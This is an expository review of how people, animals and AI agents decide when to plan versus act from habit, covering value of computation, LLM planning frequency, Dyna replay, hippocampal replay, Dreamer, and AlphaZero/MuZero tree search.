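Online chess gives better evidence on that question because players divide up their own time. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) compared how long players thought in each position with how much thinking was worth there. According to *Science of Chess*, they had the chess program Stockfish pick one move after a very shallow search, to depth 1, and another after a search to depth 15. The deeper search then scored both moves, and the difference was the estimated value of thinking.

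Players spent more time on positions where this value was higher, as the theory predicts. Since they could not know the value before thinking, they must have relied on cues they could read quickly. The result doesn't show that they thought for the optimal amount of time. A deeper search may also help Stockfish more or less than another minute of thought would help a person.

### Teaching a language model when to plan

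A language model agent plans by writing a plan before it acts, and its costs are usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of a new plan as the planning advantage:

planning advantage = E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)]

V is the future reward the agent can expect if it follows a plan. The agent should replan when the new plan's advantage in V exceeds the cost of replanning, which includes tokens, delay and instability (changing plans so often that the agent gets little done). Keramati and colleagues' model has no cost for instability, because its planner is always right.

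Paglieri and colleagues tested models on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. They first varied how often Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, had to plan. They then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to plan.

| Model and training | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | never | 0.343 | 560 |
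| 70B, no extra training | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | when it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step took more than three times as many tokens and scored barely better than never planning. In a second task, where agents searched for a path through a partly hidden network, agents that planned at every step doubled back most often, which is consistent with the idea that planning too often makes behavior unstable. The best planning frequency depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task with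 little or no planning, perhaps because the task was easy for it.

Models told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or not at all. The small model learned when to plan through two stages of training. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the large model had planned at varying intervals, then practised with reinforcement learning. It outscored the large model and wrote 85% fewer tokens than the large model's best setup. Without the imitation stage, being allowed to plan lowered its score, which suggests that an agent has to be able to make useful plans before it can learn when to make them.

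When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the agent for each token of planning, it planned less but scored about as well. They suggest that its policy had absorbed much of the planning. This resembles the shift to habit in Keramati and colleagues' simulations, although a devaluation test would be needed to show that the behaviour had become a habit. Planning less could also make the agent harder to redirect. The trained planning agent completed the game by collecting a diamond when it was given plans written by a person, but no agent completed it alone. Paglieri and colleagues argue that people could not effectively guide an agent in this way if it did not use explicit plans.

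### When more thinking makes a decision worse

In the classical theory, thinking can cost more than it gains, but before costs it can't make a decision worse on average. An ideal reasoner changes its choice only when the evidence justifies doing so. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, found that this doesn't hold for language model agents. They measured the benefit of extra computation, such as simulating the results of several actions, as

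U = E[return after extra computation] − E[return from the model's first choice]

This doesn't count the computation used, and U was still negative in some situations. On a crafting task, the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded 29.8% of the time without extra computation, but only 16.3% of the time with a method that used a fixed amount of it.

Many agents use extra computation when the model is uncertain. Li and colleagues tested this approach with three models on six tasks. When Qwen3-4B was more uncertain, extra computation tended to help more in programming (a correlation of 0.32) but less in a question-answering task (−0.33). On a fact-checking task, the correlation between uncertainty and benefit was −0.16 for one model and 0.43 for another.

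Li and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. One is that several actions look workable, in which case simulating them helps the model choose. The other is a lack of evidence, which leaves the simulations starting from the same faulty picture, so they can compound the mistake. An experiment on the question-answering task partly supported this explanation. Supplying the missing evidence moved the correlation from −0.04 to 0.31, as expected. But restricting the evidence moved it to 0.12, though the explanation suggests it should have become more negative.

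These findings weaken the argument that an agent should plan whenever its habit system is uncertain. In Keramati and colleagues' model, uncertainty makes planning worthwhile because planning always resolves it correctly. A planner with a poor model of the world may reach the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues instead used the agent's experience to learn when extra computation helps. At randomly chosen moments, they ran the agent from the same situation with and without extra computation, then trained a simple classifier to predict which would do better. The resulting agents had a higher success rate than agents using any of six rival methods in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model. When the researchers reversed the classifier's learned weights, the success rate fell by 23 to 37 percentage points on three of the six tasks. Even with the original weights, Qwen3-4B reached only 23.3% on the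 crafting task, which was lower than it would have achieved with no extra computation. Each classifier was also specific to one task and one model, so an agent that moved to a new task might need another round of trials to learn when extra computation helps.

### One budget for many questions

Because time spent on one decision is unavailable for others, Keramati and colleagues weighed the benefit of planning against the reward an animal could have earned in that time. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether language models take this lost reward into account. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with one token budget per exam. The models could see each problem's point value and could take the problems in any order or skip some. A good strategy would start with the problems likely to earn the most points per token.

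The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given, with a correlation of 0.68 between the order of the problems on the page and the order in which the models worked on them. The number of tokens used on a problem had little correlation with its point value (0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths). The models used fewer tokens on later problems, and the decline was steeper in longer exams. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the problems in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest.

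This hurt their scores. On the 20-problem exams, all seven models scored lower, by 5 points on average, than when they answered each problem separately with an equal share of the budget. Some of that gap may come from having many problems in one prompt. But even within the shared exams, when easy problems carried the most points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower with the hard problems first than with the easy ones first.

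Asking the models to plan how to use the budget made the five smaller ones spread their effort more widely. On the longest exams they covered 54% of the problems instead of 40%, but their effort followed point value no more closely than before. A point value is what an answer is currently worth, so ignoring it is somewhat like ignoring outcome devaluation. The comparison is loose because the models had not first practised with a different set of values.

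Models adapt better within a single problem. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked models to find which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. With few variables, the models mostly checked pairs one at a time. With more, they shifted toward eliminating candidates, though less so when the logical rule meant that each observation ruled out little. They also wrote more on harder versions. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can adapt like this without being rewarded for saving computation. Fan and colleagues likewise found that models used more tokens on harder problems, especially in short exams. Current models may therefore be able to adjust their effort to the problem they are working on but unable to judge whether another problem deserves it more.

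### Making the choice of computation explicit

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes this judgment as a separate step. A controller directs workers, which are either single calls to a model or coding agents. In each cycle it reviews the workers' output, lists possible next computations, judges which is worth the computation it would use given the remaining budget, and assigns the work. A language model writes this assessment, which therefore only approximates the value of computation. The comparison agent had the same workers and the same limit on model calls, but chose each next step in a single call.

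At the largest budgets, the explicit controller scored higher with all three models on all four benchmarks, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark. The clearest gain on long tasks came on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program it can run but whose code it can't read. With GPT-5.5, the controller passed 71.5% of the tests, compared with 63.7% for the comparison agent and 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

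The comparison agent with GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of its allowance on ProgramBench, so it may have stopped too early. But working longer helped little with another model, Opus 4.8. The comparison agent roughly doubled its calls when its allowance rose from 400 to 1,200, and its score rose from 62.7% to 65.3%. The controller also kept a shorter record of its progress and used its memory differently, so weighing the options may not explain all of its advantage.

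Dahal and colleagues counted the controller's own calls against the budget. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the explicit controller scored 56.6% on ProgramBench, about six points below the comparison agent. With 1,200 calls it scored 67.2%, about two points above. Deciding what to think about used calls that the workers needed, and the benefit outweighed this loss only with the larger budget.

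## Cooperation through training: a model that teaches habits offline

Planning at the moment of choice takes time, but animals and machines also have idle periods, such as between two trips or during a night's sleep, when planning would not delay any action. In one version of the cooperation account, the planner works during these periods. It uses its model of the world to generate experience for the habit system to learn from, and the habit system then makes every choice alone. This design needs no arbiter, because the planner affects behaviour only through training.

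### The Dyna algorithm

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, presented agents built this way under the name Dyna. One version, Dyna-Q, repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state s and choose an action a, usually the one with the highest cached value.
2. Take the action, then observe the reward r and the next state s′.
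3. Update the cached value: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].
4. Record in the model that action a in state s led to r and s′.
5. Pick a state and an action, get the predicted reward and next state from the model, and apply the update in step 3 to them. Do this k times.
6. Return to step 1.

The update in step 3 is the courier's rule with one addition, the value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Step 5 is a form of replay, which means reactivating stored or simulated experience to learn from it. The model's predictions affect behaviour only by changing the cached values, so "no planning intervenes between perception and action" (*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, 1991).

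Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tested several versions in a small maze with a reward only at the goal. With 100 simulated steps for each real one, the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without simulation it improved much more slowly, because each trip extended what it had learned by only one step back from the goal.

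Sutton then blocked the maze's short path and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 steps, using ten simulated steps per real one. Another version, which stored action tendencies separately from values, earned almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the change. Its old habits may have limited what it practised in simulation, because it drew its simulated actions from its own policy, while Dyna-Q drew them at random.

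In a second test, a shortcut opened while the old path still worked. The only agent to find it had an exploration bonus, which made an action more attractive the longer the agent had gone without trying it. The other agents never returned to the place that had changed, so their models stayed wrong and replay from those models could not reveal the shortcut.

### Five replays, or five hundred

If the operator's announcement in the courier example changes the robot's model to predict a reward of 0 on the left route, each replay of that route lowers its cached value exactly as an unrewarded trip would. Five replays therefore replace the five wasted trips, and the robot goes right on its next trip.

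Replay also works when a reward increases. If the right route now earns 20, four replays raise its cached value from 6 to 10.8, and the robot switches to it. An arbiter that relies on prediction errors could miss this change.

Both results require the model to include the new reward. If it doesn't, replay can preserve the habit. Suppose the robot replays the left route twice after each real trip, using old records in which it earned 10. Each real trip lowers the cached value, but the two replays raise it again, and it settles at about 7.0, so the robot never switches, however many unrewarded trips it makes.

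The robot must also replay the right memories. Suppose it has 100 state-action pairs in memory and picks among them at random. The left route comes up once in 100 updates on average, so five replays of it take about 500 updates. Even after 500 updates, there is a 44% chance that the robot still prefers the left. If it makes only ten replays after each trip, real losses usually reverse its preference before the replays do. The replays have about a one-in-three chance of saving it at least one wasted trip.

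*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) explains that Dyna can achieve the same effect as planning if it has enough time for offline replay. With too little replay, it falls back to ordinary cached learning. It also does badly in truly new situations, which replay has not prepared it for.

### Learning between decisions in people

*Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) tested whether people learn this way, using a two-step task. On the first screen, option A paid 2 cents and led to a second screen where the choices paid 1 or 2 cents. Option B paid 1 cent but led to a screen where the choices paid 10 or 25 cents.

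People first learned which option led where, without any rewards. They then made 20 paid choices on the first screen alone, and mostly chose A. Next they started directly on the second screens and learned the rewards there. Finally they made 10 more choices on the first screen, without seeing what they earned. In some conditions they had to count high-pitched tones during part of the task, which leaves less mental capacity for planning.

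| Experiment and condition | Chose B before | Chose B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no tones | 12% | 56% |
| 1: tones while learning the second-screen rewards | 11% | 41% |
| 2: tones, 30 learning trials | 13% | 33% |
| 2: tones, 50 learning trials | 10% | 54% |
| 3: tones, no rest afterwards | 12% | 40% |
| 3: tones, then three minutes of rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4: no tones | 10% | 46% |
| 4: tones during the final choices | 8% | 48% |

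Counting tones while learning the new rewards reduced the shift toward B. Twenty more learning trials removed this reduction. Three minutes of sitting quietly with piano music increased the shift, although the rest provided no new information. Counting tones during the final choices made no detectable difference. These results suggest that people had revised the value of B before they chose.

Switching to B was a mistake, because the final choices paid only for the first screen, where A still earned more. A correct planner would have stayed with A. Ordinary cached learning would have done the same, because nobody went from the first screen to the second after learning what the second paid. Dyna predicts the switch because replay adds the later rewards to B's cached value. That value is a single number, so the later rewards can't be separated out when they stop counting.

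Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead have planned at the end but wrongly looked two steps ahead. The final experiment counts against this, since counting tones should have disrupted such planning. In the version shown in the table, participants were also told that the final rewards did not depend on second-screen choices. Still, the experiments measured only choices and response times, so they can't show that anyone replayed anything during the rest.

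Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, used brain imaging to look for the replay itself. Twenty-four people played a thief who searched buildings for money in two steps. After learning a building, they practised only its second step, with three 30-second rest periods. In half the blocks, the rewards at that step changed, making a different first choice best.

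If the second-step pictures were scenes, the first-step picture was a face, and vice versa. Momennejad and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise brain activity for faces and for scenes, then measured how strongly activity for the first-step category appeared during rest, when participants had not seen that category for some time. In blocks where the rewards had changed, people with more of this activity were more likely to switch to the better first choice (rank correlation 0.54). There was no such relation in control blocks (−0.13), and the difference between the two correlations was statistically significant.

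This supports replay as the mechanism but doesn't establish it. The classifier detected a category of picture, not a memory of a particular place, and a correlation across 24 people doesn't show that replay caused the switch. Evidence on choices is also mixed. The 2022 study *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* found signs of such updating in people's ratings of the options but not in their choices.

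### Gain and need

Random replay is wasteful, so an agent or animal with limited time needs some way to choose what to replay. An older method in artificial intelligence, prioritized sweeping, starts from surprises: when a reward differs from what the agent expected, it updates the states that lead there. According to *Exploring replay* (2025), Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw combined this method with Dyna to derive a rule for ordering replays. The rule ranks each possible replay by how much future reward it would add:

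value of a replay = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the agent can expect per visit to a state because the replay changes its policy there:

gain = Σ [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] × Q_new(s, a), summed over the actions a

Here π_old and π_new are the policies before and after the replay, and Q_new is the updated value. If the replay leaves the policy unchanged, the gain is zero. Need is the number of times the agent expects to visit the state, with later visits discounted:

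need = Σ γ^i × P(the agent is in s after i steps), summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

This applies the value of computation to single memories. Suppose the courier robot replays the left route once with a learning rate of 1, which lowers the route's cached value from 10 to 0. The robot now goes right and earns 6 instead of 0, so the gain is 6. If it passes the junction on every trip and discounts each later trip by another 10%, the need is 10 and the replay is worth 6 × 10 = 60. The same update at a junction the robot will never pass again is worth nothing, because the need is 0.

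The rule fails with a learning rate of 0.1. The first replay lowers the value of going left only to 9, so the robot would still go left and the gain is zero. Only the fifth replay changes the choice, so a rule that values each replay separately gives no reason to start. One-step estimates of the value of computation have the same fault, which makes agents that use them stop computing too early. Mattar and Daw set the learning rate to 1 in their simulations, which avoids the problem in a deterministic world.

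The rule predicts the direction of replay as well as its content. After an unexpected reward, the gain is largest from updating the action that led to it. That update then creates a gain from updating the action before it, so replay runs backward along the route. Before a journey, need is greatest for the places just ahead, so replay tends to run forward.

### What animals replay

Place cells in rats allow a detailed test. These neurons in the hippocampus fire when the animal is at a particular location. While a rat rests or sleeps, they can fire in rapid sequences that trace a route. Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki reported in 2007 that, as the rule predicts, most forward sequences occurred before a run along a track (841 of 887) and most backward sequences occurred after one (395 of 464).

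Rewards also affect replay as predicted. Ellen Ambrose and colleagues found that backward replay increased when a reward grew and decreased when it shrank, while forward replay stayed about the same. Prioritized sweeping treats good and bad surprises alike, so it doesn't explain why backward replay decreased when the reward shrank. Gain does, because a bad surprise changes the policy only when the animal has a better option. Rats that had received shocks at the end of a track did replay the path to that end, and then avoided it. In people, however, Momennejad and colleagues found that stronger brain responses to surprises of either kind were associated with more replay, which fits prioritized sweeping.

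Replay seems to influence what rats do next. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* (2020) reports that rats replayed an efficient path before they first used it, and that they needed such replays for the new behaviour to become stable. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay*, found that replay just before or after movement favoured the rat's current route and predicted how accurately the rat would choose. Replay during long pauses showed no such preference, so some replay may serve a purpose other than guiding the next decision.

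*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports similar evidence from humans. Participants replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After feedback, they instead replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which Wimmer and colleagues interpret as preserving memories. Gain and need don't easily explain this second pattern, because need would usually favour the paths a person takes often.

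Simpler rules may also fit the recordings. In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023) recorded rats on two tracks and found that the rats replayed a track more during sleep when they had run more laps on it, and less when it was more familiar. Gain and need could produce both effects, since more laps make future visits more predictable and familiarity leaves less to learn. But the number of times a rat had replayed a track while awake was enough to predict which track it would replay in sleep.

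The rule also has a practical weakness, because to calculate the gain, the agent must know what a replay would change before deciding whether to do it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* (2023) describes an alternative that chooses replays from past experience and the layout of the environment. In simulated navigation, agents using it learned almost as well as agents using Mattar and Daw's rule. An animal using the alternative might be slower to replay a place whose reward has changed if it rarely goes there.

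### Policies trained in imagination

Dyna stored its model as a table, which works only when the world has few states. In 2020 Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer, which replaces the table with a neural network called a world model. The tutorial *Dyna: Integrating Planning and Learning* lists Dreamer among Dyna's successors. The network compresses each camera image into a state, then predicts the next state and the reward for any action. Starting from states the agent has actually visited, the policy acts inside the model for a few steps at a time and learns from the predicted rewards. In the real world, the policy acts without any search.

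Dyna-Q learns its values from real and simulated experience, while Dreamer's policy learns only from imagined experience. When the real reward changes, Dreamer's reward predictor must therefore change first, and then the policy must train in the updated world model. An operator who can replace the reward predictor directly could retrain the policy without the agent making any mistakes in the real environment. If the predictor has to learn the new reward from experience, the agent must first act on the old objective and find that it is no longer rewarded.

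The method has since spread to much harder tasks. The third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Later that year, Dreamer 4 learned to reach diamonds from recorded play alone, by practising inside its world model. By 2026, researchers were using imagined practice to improve robot policies first trained to imitate people.

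Practicing one task inside a world model can damage a robot's other skills. Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Dream to Remember* using DiWA, a method that retrains a robot's whole policy inside such a model. The original policy averaged 63.7% success on eight simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer. Training it on one task raised success on that task to 79.2% on average, but lowered success across all eight by 43.9 percentage points. The policy uses the same weights for every task, so changing them for one task alters its actions in the others.

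### Rehearsing old behaviour on purpose

Tharwat and colleagues used the world model to prevent this loss. Their method leaves the original policy fixed and trains a small network to steer it. The original policy turns random noise into actions, so the steering network can improve those actions by choosing the noise. While this network learns a new task, the world model also generates imagined runs of earlier tasks, each starting from a stored first image. Training then minimises

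loss = loss on the new task + λ × average departure from earlier behaviour

The departure measures how far the network's choices of noise have moved from the earlier ones, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. When the new task is also learned in imagination, another term discourages actions far from those of the original policy.

Tharwat and colleagues taught robots eight tasks in sequence on each of two simulated benchmarks, CALVIN and LIBERO. On CALVIN, the robot got better at tasks it could already do by practising entirely inside a world model. On LIBERO, it practised new tasks in the simulator and used the world model only for rehearsal.

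| Method | CALVIN: final success | LIBERO: final success |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.7% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuning the policy with a small set of added weights | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| Steering without rehearsal | 63.6% | 16.9% |
| Steering, with the penalty on stored first images only | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Steering, with rehearsal on stored runs | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Steering, with rehearsal on imagined runs | 74.8% | 74.9% |

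On LIBERO, rehearsing imagined runs worked about as well as rehearsing stored ones, and it required keeping about 400 images instead of 59,000. Rehearsing the first images alone helped much less, so the network had to revisit the states that each old task passes through. A real robot arm that learned three tasks in sequence retained an average improvement of 30 percentage points with rehearsal and 15 without it. That test used only 20 attempts per task at each stage.

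The LIBERO world model was too inaccurate for training policies on the new tasks. Policies that imitated real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% for policies that imitated the model's versions of the same demonstrations. Learning a new task requires accurate predictions about actions the agent has not mastered. The same model was still good enough for rehearsal, which preserves old behaviour by having the agent repeat old choices in situations that need to be only roughly familiar.

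Rehearsal in Tharwat and colleagues' method also ignores reward. Replaying an old task trains the network to act as it did before, whether or not anyone still wants the result. In Dyna, by contrast, replaying the courier's left route with the new reward lowers the route's value. Rehearsing old behavior is useful when an operator adds a task and wants to keep the others. But when an operator withdraws a task or changes what counts as success in it, the operator must remove the old version from the list of tasks to rehearse. Otherwise, the method would teach the outdated task to the new steering network it trains at every stage.

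## Cooperation within a decision: learned policies that guide tree search

A planner can also use the habit system during a decision. A chess player with about thirty possible moves each turn can't examine every continuation. A learned policy can direct the planner to moves that have usually worked well, and a learned value function can estimate how good a position is where the planner stops searching. Unlike in Dyna, the two systems then work together on each decision, and the planner makes the final choice.

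### AlphaZero and MuZero

The programs that made this method famous are now several years old. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, which serves as the policy prior, and an estimate of the position's value. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

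1. Selection: starting from the current position, repeatedly take the action with the highest score until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: use the network to get a policy prior and a value for the new position.
4. Backup: include that value in the running average of every action on the path, and raise each action's visit count by one.

The score in the first step is

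score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value from the simulations that took action a in this position, and P(a) is the probability the policy prior gives a. N is the number of simulations that have chosen an action in this position, and n(a) is how many of them chose a. The constant c sets how much the prior counts. The second term starts out large for actions the prior favours and shrinks as the search visits them, so early simulations follow the prior and later ones depend more on the values found. After the last simulation, the program plays the action with the most visits or picks one at random with probability proportional to its visits.

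The search also trains the network. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a), summed over the actions a

where z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to a. The search usually chooses better than the prior alone, so copying its visit counts improves the prior, and a better prior makes the next search more effective. Researchers call this loop expert iteration, because the network imitates the search as a student would imitate an expert. The resulting policy is a habit learned from planning. In chess, AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

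AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead. The model compresses what the agent observes into a hidden state, then predicts the rewards, policies and values that would follow from a sequence of actions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and beat the best earlier model-free agent on 42 of 57 Atari games.

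The difference affects how easily an operator could change the objective. In AlphaZero, the operator could rewrite the rule that scores a finished game. In MuZero, the network itself predicts rewards, and training only requires the hidden state to keep information that helps predict rewards, policies or values. The hidden state may therefore lack information that a new objective needs.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already presents this line of work as historically important and lists successors that learn from recorded data, handle chance events or choose among complex actions. Much of the work on planning in 2025 and 2026 uses learned models that predict what a camera would show, and several of these planners have no policy prior.

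### Searching in training and searching at the moment of choice

MuZero's results don't show whether search is more useful for training the network or for choosing actions afterwards. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, compared versions of MuZero that used search at different stages. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robot control, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a small board. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

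| Where the agent used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| computing the policy's training targets | 68.5 |
| both of these | 90.3 |
| both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Hamrick and colleagues found that searching before each choice added only 7.4 percentage points over MuZero's trained policy alone, although it was crucial in Go and in one of the control tasks. Raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that MuZero played Atari games well using only its policy, as if the network had absorbed the benefits of search. Using more than about 100 simulations brought no further improvement in their tests.

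These tests mostly used the same task as training, where a policy that has copied the search's choices should need search least. In one experiment, Hamrick and colleagues moved agents to new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Searching with a perfect simulator helped, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved.

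Another of their tests suggests that the prior saves time and also protects the search from errors in the value network. When they replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn and ignores the prior, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. Their explanation is that the value network makes its largest errors on actions the policy rarely takes, so a search that examines those actions often finds one that looks much better than it is. The prior keeps the search among actions the policy takes more often, where the values are more reliable. However, when the objective changes, the best action may be one the policy rarely takes.

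### How people limit their planning

People also seem to use cached values partway through a plan. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this strategy plan-until-habit. A person simulates the first k steps, adds up the rewards, and uses a cached value for everything after that:

Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k × Q_habit(s_k, a_k)

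Here r₀ is the reward predicted for the first step, γ is the discount factor, and Q_habit is the cached value of the best action in the state s_k that the simulation reaches. With k = 0 this is pure habit, and with a large enough k it is pure planning. The cached value does the same job as AlphaZero's value network.

To measure k, the researchers gave people two choices in a row, which led to one of four final pictures. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time. Only one picture gave a reward at a time, and the reward moved to a different picture after about five trials. Suppose the first choice has its usual result, the second has its unusual one, and the person gets a reward. Someone who plans all the way to the end should change the first choice on the next trial, because the other option is now the better route to that picture. Someone who plans only one step should repeat the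 first choice, because the screen it usually leads to has just gained value. A purely habitual person would repeat any rewarded first choice, even one that had its unusual result.

Fifteen people had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning, with no contribution from pure habit, best explained the first choices. The group with less time relied more on one-step planning. Ignoring everything after the first step would not explain these results, because the first step never brings a reward and both options would look equally good.

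Plan-until-habit predicts that a person will respond immediately to an announced change in a reward up to k steps away, but keep using the old value of any reward further away. Time pressure would then make people slower to act on news about distant rewards. Keramati and colleagues did not announce where the reward had moved, so their experiment doesn't test this prediction directly.

People also cut out whole branches of a plan. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues asked 46 volunteers to plan sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes, where each move won or lost a known amount. Some moves lost 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140. People tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss, so they missed the gain that followed. In the fitted model, 40 of the 46 were more likely to stop after a large loss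 than elsewhere.

This shortcut did not reduce the rewards available to the group with losses of 140, where an equally good route always avoided the large loss. It did reduce them substantially in the group with losses of 70, but that group pruned about as much. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex, not a strategy that people adjust to the rewards. People also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as gains, but this did not explain the pruning.

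Like a policy prior, the reflex determines which branches the planner examines, so the planner can't discover that a branch it skips has become worthwhile. But Huys and colleagues found no sign that people used cached values in place of the branches they cut. People may therefore use cached values for outcomes beyond the point where planning stops in some tasks, and treat those outcomes as worth nothing in others.

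### The courier with a policy prior

In the courier example, suppose the robot's policy prior gives the left route a probability of 0.99 and c = 1. Suppose also that values run from 0 to 1, so the old rewards of 10 and 6 become 1 and 0.6. As in MuZero, the search gives untried actions a value of 0. The operator then announces that deliveries on the left earn nothing, and the search's model includes the new reward.

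Every simulation of the left route now returns 0, but the search continues to choose it. After N simulations, all of them on the left, the scores are

left: 0 + 0.99 × √N ÷ (1 + N)
right: 0 + 0.01 × √N

Right scores higher only when 1 + N exceeds 99, so the search first tries it after 99 simulations. With a prior of 0.90 for left, it does so after 9.

| Situation | Prior for left | Value found for left | Simulations before trying right |
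|---|---|---|---|
| Left now earns nothing | 0.90 | 0 | 9 |
| Left now earns nothing | 0.99 | 0 | 99 |
| Left now earns nothing, but the value network is out of date | 0.90 | 1 | 118 |
| Left now earns nothing, but the value network is out of date | 0.99 | 1 | about 10,200 |
| Left still earns 10 and right now earns 20 | 0.99 | 0.5 | about 2,700 |

The rows with an outdated value network assume that the deliveries are too far along the routes for the simulations to reach, so the search uses the network's old estimate instead of the new reward. More search wouldn't help, because even after trying the right route, the search would compare 0.6 with 1 and continue to favour the left. The last row uses a scale on which 20 counts as 1. Only the prior is out of date in that row, but the search takes far longer to discover that the right route has improved than it would to abandon a left route that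 had become worthless.

If the robot takes the route with the most visits, it will go right only if the search visits right more often than left. With a prior of 0.99 and correct values, that happens after 199 simulations. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. A robot that ran 800 would go right on its first trip after the announcement, while one that ran 50 would go left, even though all 50 had found nothing there.

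Expert iteration could then make the mistake permanent. With 50 simulations, every visit goes left, so training on the visit counts would strengthen the old habit by pushing the prior for left from 0.99 toward 1. With 800, the search visits left 99 times and right 701 times, so the same training would remove the habit by pushing the prior for left toward 0.12.

AlphaZero reduces this risk during training by mixing random noise into the prior. If noise made up 40% of the prior and were split evenly between the routes, right's share would rise from 0.01 to about 0.21, and the search would try it after three simulations. Programs usually leave out the noise outside training. The search could also treat untried actions as worth 1 instead of 0. It would then try right on its second simulation as long as its value for left was correct, but in a game with many moves it would waste simulations on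 bad ones.

### Old networks in a changed maze

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested a similar problem in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*. They trained AlphaZero agents to cross a small grid with two walls, each with one gap, and then moved the gaps. The search used a correct model of the new maze, but the policy and value networks still reflected the old one. When both gaps had switched sides, the standard agent performed poorly even with a relatively large number of simulations. Removing the prior from the selection rule helped in some mazes where only one gap had moved, but didn't solve the problem.

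The main problem was the value network, which still gave high values to the squares in front of a gap that had closed. Bumping into the wall had no penalty and left the agent where it was, so each bump lowered the estimated value only by the 5% discount for a lost step. In one test by Tamassia and Böhmer, the search built a tree of 512 positions, and the agent still got stuck at the wall.

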